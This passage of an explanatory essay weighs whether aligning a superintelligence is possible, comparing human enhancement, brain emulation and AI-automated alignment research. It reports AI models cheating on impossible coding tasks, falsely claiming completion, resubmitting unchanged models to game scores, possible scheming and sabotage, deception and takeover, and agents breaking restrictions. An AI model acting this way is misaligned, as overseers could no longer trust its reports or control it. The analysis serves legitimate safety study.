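Everything so far assumes that a sufficiently intelligent builder could align a superintelligence, which some researchers deny. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. Großmann claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that there is no general guarantee even with a specified target, and that aligned systems could still do great harm together.

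His case against a guarantee relies partly on results about computation. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so in the worst cases every known method takes time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Whether a system that can run any program meets an alignment condition on every possible input is undecidable, which means that no procedure can always give the right answer, however long it runs.

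If a checker could always determine whether a program will ever do something harmful, we could also use it to determine whether any harmless program ever finishes. We would add an instruction to do harm as soon as the program finishes, then check whether the modified program ever does harm. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on who designs the checker, so greater intelligence wouldn't make one possible.

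However, the result rules out only a checker that works for every program. An aligned AI requires building only one system, and its builders can choose a design that is easier to understand. Programmers routinely prove that the programs they write will finish, although no general test for this exists. Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to check, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He claims that general guarantees are unavailable in the open world. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence could have a checkable design.

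Some of his other reasons suggest that alignment is difficult, not that it is impossible. Training works with a finite set of examples and imperfect measures of what people want, so a system may learn to score well without learning the intended goal. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a model of the world, a precise safety requirement and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann rightly objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world, but more intelligent researchers could presumably build a better model. An obstacle that shrinks as researchers become more capable is a reason to think C is high, which assumes that C exists.

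He also argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. A system that fails once in a billion actions and takes ten billion actions a day will fail about ten times a day. These failures matter far more if one of them can destroy everything or spread to other systems than if people or other AIs can correct each one. An AI whose goals are good for humanity could make mistakes and still help repair them, so an aligned AI as defined here doesn't have to be faultless.

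Intelligence may be less help in deciding whose values to use. Großmann points out that people's values differ, change over time, and may change because of the AI itself. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that people, companies and countries are not aligned with one another, let alone with other animals, so no AI could be aligned with all of them. Someone else agreed that such alignment was probably impossible, but didn't see why it was the only acceptable target. A superintelligence that followed the will of almost any psychologically normal person would not turn the world into paperclips. If "good for humanity" means an outcome that most people could live with, disagreement about values doesn't make it impossible.

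Another commenter doubted that even a modest target would last. Each generation descended from our fish ancestors was only slightly smarter than the one before and resembled it, but after hundreds of millions of years, the descendants care about religion and national prestige. AIs that design their own successors could drift in the same way, and faster. If each generation preserved 99% of its predecessor's concern for people, about 37% would remain after a hundred generations. Unlike fish, an aligned superintelligence could foresee the drift and try to prevent it, but whether it would succeed is unknown.

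The record can't show whether the problem is impossible or C is very high, because unenhanced researchers would keep failing in either case. If the 38% in the table for humans being below C is divided equally between these possibilities, each gets 19%, and no number of further failures will favour one over the other. A proof could distinguish them. Unenhanced people proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will finish, and they might also be able to prove that no aligned superintelligence is possible. They would have much more trouble discovering that a solution exists but is beyond them. More intelligent researchers might find a solution if there is one. If there is none, they could only recognise this sooner, and the only safe course would be not to build a superintelligence.

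## What follows if humans fall short

If humans fall short but more intelligent researchers could succeed, people could try to enhance human intelligence, emulate brains, or hand the research to AI systems. Any of these would have to raise the available ability from H to C before somebody builds a misaligned AI.

### How far enhancement could raise human ability

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on intelligence amplification. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion should reach that score. The highest scorer alive should be at around 195, so meeting the target would raise H by only about ten points, and the bigger change would be in the number of people near the top.

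His preferred method is to give a child a genome with many variants linked to high IQ. The genetic score he uses explains just over 12% of the differences in IQ between people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third and supposes that a genome could be ten standard deviations above average on the score. The expected gain is then

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

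Choosing among ordinary embryos achieves far less. The best of ten embryos should score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, but siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of the whole population. With a correlation of 0.35, the expected gain is

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 6 IQ points.

To get much further, scientists would have to edit many variants in a stem cell, assemble a genome from chosen chromosomes, or repeat the selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory. Benson-Tilsen thinks making the genome is probably not very hard. The main obstacle is epigenetic. The cell also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop into a healthy child, and nobody fully understands how to produce them.

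The 50 points are an extrapolation from a correlation measured among ordinary people, and nobody has ever lived with a genome ten standard deviations above average. With the weaker score from the studies of ancient DNA, which explained 5.2% of the variation, the same calculation gives 34 points. There is also a general reason to expect side effects, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law: if evolution could easily have raised intelligence without drawbacks, it probably would have. A brain that needs more food is hardly a problem today, but other drawbacks might still matter.

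Suppose that 100,000 children of average parents gained the full 50 points. Their average IQ would be 150, and with the usual spread about 135 of them should reach 195, the level of the most intelligent person now alive. About 12 should reach 205. That would help enormously if alignment needs a few hundred people of the highest ability, but it would do little if C is as far above H as indifference over pairs suggests, because the average shortfall under that assumption was a third of the whole scale.

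Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, adults are past the periods when the brain learns most easily, and the edits would miss many cells. The editing tools are also hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA.

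He also considers electrical links between brains or between distant parts of one brain. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a large effect would take more than a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. He dismisses drugs and brain training as too weak.

### Whether people can afford to wait

This example assumes that edited adults could align an AI 25 years from now, after 15 years of developing the technique and 10 of research. Selected children would take 45 years, with 10 to develop the technique, 25 to grow up and train, and 10 for research. The table shows the chance that no misaligned AI appears before each group finishes, for three invented levels of yearly risk.

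| | 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited adults, 25 years | 78% | 47% | 7% |
| Selected children, 45 years | 64% | 25% | 1% |

At 10% a year, enhancement is nearly hopeless unless people first stop or greatly slow AI development. Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2008, arguing that waiting could be fatal. Dai replied that aligned AI may be the slower route.

Both can be right. Suppose that somebody could build a misaligned AI in 30 years, that enhanced people could align one in 45, and that unenhanced people would need 100. Waiting for enhancement is fatal unless someone delays AI by 15 years, but working on aligned AI directly would require a delay of 70 years. If unenhanced people needed only 25 years, they would finish in time, and it would be a mistake to wait. It is therefore useful to compare the delays the two plans require, which depend on how far C is above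 H.

Yudkowsky has since come to support enhancement, and he and Nate Soares argue for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that humans are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell whether they have. Alchemists, similarly, were often convinced they understood how to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would eventually expect success only when they were going to succeed.

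They also argue that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI may have motives that nobody understands. They accept that a group of very able people might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they suggest starting with people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

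They think AI companies would have to stop racing to build AI first, because a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They are uncertain whether enhancement would work even then, and recommend it as one of several options that deserve more investment.

The weakest part of their case is the inference that greater intelligence brings better judgement. Selecting on genetic scores for IQ favours whatever IQ tests measure, and Muehlhauser doubted that rationality keeps improving with IQ above about 140. If rationality does level off, enhanced researchers could be as overconfident as the alchemists and more capable of acting on their mistakes.

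A critic in a forum discussion complained that Yudkowsky had reinvented the AI companies' plan, with enhanced people in place of AIs. Both plans leave alignment to smarter minds that don't exist yet. The critic preferred AIs, because people may restrict and inspect an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a human. That is a real advantage, but it has to be weighed against the advantage that enhanced people start with human motives.

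### Whether smarter people would speed up dangerous AI

Some of the people born with higher intelligence would presumably work for AI companies. If all 135 exceptional people in the earlier example split between alignment and machine learning at the 2023 ratio of roughly one to 300, fewer than one would work on alignment.

Benson-Tilsen answers this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), partly with a reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be odd if the current level were the safest, so making people more intelligent probably helps. But anyone who accepts Dai's upside-down U will reject the first premise. On that curve, less intelligence could well reduce the risk, because people far enough below the building level can't build a superintelligence.

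His argument about ideas is better. If people get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, thinking a problem through in advance matters more in alignment than in capability research, and more intelligent people should be better at it. This supports the view that enhancement raises the chance of alignment by a larger factor than it raises the chance of disaster, but it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to outweigh a 300-to-one imbalance in the number of people.

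Like Dai, Benson-Tilsen expects more intelligent people to see the danger sooner. If many people who were obviously more capable than today's AI researchers said that superintelligence must not be built, those researchers would find it harder to carry on. He concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

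His last reply is that if society steers its most able people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that might take more intelligence to solve. That may be true in the long run, but it helps little if the first generation of enhanced people chooses careers before anyone has solved it.

### Emulated brains

Emulating human researchers would at first increase only their speed and number. A hundred emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than people would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. If each researcher-year has a one-in-a-million chance of solving alignment, they would have a 63% chance of succeeding within ten years, compared with 0.1% for a hundred people working at normal speed. If there is a hard threshold above human intelligence, they would have no chance at any speed. Experiments could also slow them down, because training a large AI would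 take as long as it does now.

To make an emulated brain think better as well as faster, someone would have to change it. Most random changes would make a brain worse, so Mennen's method of testing altered copies would create many damaged minds. The method would also be slow from the emulations' point of view, because the only known way to test a copy's ability is to give it time to attempt hard tasks.

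If each round removed 1% of the original's concern for people, as in the earlier example of successive AIs, about 90% would remain after ten rounds. That supports Mennen's plan of stopping early. He also suggested leaving long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds could work out how to limit further drift. Either precaution fails if a competitor skips it, so he thought emulation would be safer under strict regulation or a monopoly.

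He pointed out that the first volunteers might be a poor choice for this work because the selection process would tend to exclude cautious people. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, which would attract people with a high tolerance for risk. Those who then agreed to experiment on themselves would also have to be comfortable with creating broken copies.

Benson-Tilsen considers emulation riskier than the genetic methods, which start from a working human brain and modify it. Neuroscientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but they know very little about the processes that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. The deeper parts of the brain, which have more to do with values, are also more varied in structure than the cortex and would be harder to model. An emulation could therefore be good at reasoning before anyone had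 reproduced the original person's motives.

Brain research might also produce AI first. A commenter on Mennen's post argued that scientists would have to scan many small pieces of brain before they could scan a whole one, and that developers could use the data to train AI systems. These systems would arrive years before the first emulated person and wouldn't have that person's values. Mennen replied that evolution had fitted the brain's layout to real neurons, so scans might not help much with artificial networks. He admitted that he wasn't sure and that he hadn't considered training an AI to imitate brain activity directly. He advised speeding up brain scanning but not neuron modelling, since emulation needs both and neuron models seemed more useful for building AI.

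AI has advanced a lot since 2016 without this data. Emulation now looks more likely to follow powerful AI than to precede it, and AI may even make it possible. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists AI-assisted brain emulation as one alternative to having AI do the alignment research. It could provide enhanced human labour quickly and in large amounts, but people would need an AI they could trust with the neuroscience.

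### Is there a safe window for AI researchers?

AI systems are the fastest route to greater intelligence, since developers are already building them. But a misaligned AI that is capable enough to solve alignment may also be capable of deceiving people or taking power. A safe plan seems to need a range of AI ability that is high enough for the research but too low to be dangerous.

A writer on LessWrong argued that there is probably no window in which AIs are capable enough to solve alignment but can still be trusted to help. The writer's reason is that an AI that spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AIs will work out that its own goals differ from its developers' and wonder why it should help them. Even if such a window exists, companies may miss it. If it is half as wide as the typical jump in capability between models, a developer who isn't aiming for it has a 50% chance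 of missing it.

The edges of the window aren't fixed, however. If people do the hardest parts of the research, a less capable AI can help with the rest, and good security raises the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous. Some researchers hope to get useful work out of misaligned AIs by monitoring them and restricting what they can do. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows that such restrictions can fail even on AIs well below superintelligence.

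The researcher whose scenario the writer had criticised gave a different reply. He was thinking mainly of AIs that people could trust, and thought an AI only slightly better than the top human experts might be much easier to make trustworthy than a superintelligence would be to align. Such an AI would have to pursue its developers' aims in practice, including on tasks that are hard to check, but it could then help to align its successor even if its own values weren't perfect. Less capable AIs could help to build it by multiplying the amount of work people can do.

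The writer answered that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, a specific goal. Anyone who could make the first AI trustworthy would already have solved most of the problem. The writer and the researcher therefore disagree about how much easier that first step is. If the researcher is right, the window matters much less.

Carlsmith calls the first step an "alignment MVP", borrowing the idea of a minimum viable product from Jan Leike. He means AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they could never align a superintelligence themselves.

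He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research as well as the top experts. If so, someone will probably have an AI that can do such research before people lose control. That counts against the claim that no window exists, but the top experts' level is roughly H. If C is above H, a million human-level AIs have the same limitation as fast emulations. They help if the threshold is soft, or if they can align something slightly more capable than themselves and repeat the step.

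Carlsmith accepts that even this may not be enough. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or turn to enhanced humans. But he says anyone who expects an alignment MVP to fail should explain why enhanced humans would do better. One possible answer is that enhanced humans would be well above the present human level, while an alignment MVP might only just reach it.

### Whether people could check the work

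AI help is useful only if people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to improve a score; ordinary science, which people can test with experiments and mathematics; and conceptual research, which they can assess mostly by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating the first two. Much alignment research is ordinary science, and AIs could use that kind of work to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

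AIs that secretly want power would make this much harder, since they might sabotage their research or withhold their best ideas. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could go badly wrong even if the AIs aren't scheming. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training rewards AIs for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

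Current models already sometimes cheat or misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. People can catch this behavior fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, but they wouldn't know that about an open research question.

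Combining correct results can also mislead people. Suppose that five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, that chance is at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Copies of the same AI model working as researchers are especially likely to share assumptions.

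People might discover such mistakes only after deploying a misaligned AI, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AIs must learn to do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably the first time. Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or use AI to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither method is established yet.

### Experiments with automated researchers

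Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested AI on very different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of users and harmful compliance. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model and could see each other's results. Each method they proposed had about thirty minutes of training on one processor before a separate program scored it. The agents worked for up to 48 hours.

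The agents' leading methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field proposed 30 methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

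The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the best of so many also favors lucky scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score should still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The tests on unseen problems show that the improvements were real, but the size of the lead over the human ideas is less reliable.

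Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help either. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues think this suggests that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. It may also suggest that the task depended little on the initial idea. The agents mostly adapted known methods, and 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery were variations on a single approach from the literature.

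Another test gives some evidence on whether a weaker AI can help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging for a small gap in capability, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults that people knew to look for.

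Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with a $3,000 budget for model use, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

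They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and started from sensible hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' first ideas. But they abandoned the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

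Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Chen's experiment tested how well agents search when they can try something, see a score within the hour and try again. Kirgis's experiment tested agents' judgement about which ideas deserve more work and when a question has a good answer. This judgement is closer to the kind of insight that could put alignment beyond human researchers, and the agents were worse at it than the people who wrote the original papers.

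Search can still make up for a good deal of missing ability where a reliable score exists. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher, so the same money buys more than 37 times as many agent hours. If each step down in ability makes success ten times less likely, the extra hours make up for about one and a half steps. But someone has to notice a fault and build a test for it before the agents can start. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when an AI works independently for days, which would make each attempt much slower. Capability research could then advance faster than alignment research, because its feedback is easier to obtain.

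AI research could be useful even if it never finds a way to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests that it could produce evidence that neither people nor trustworthy AIs are close to a solution. People would then have a stronger reason to agree to the delay that enhancement needs, or to not build superintelligence at all.
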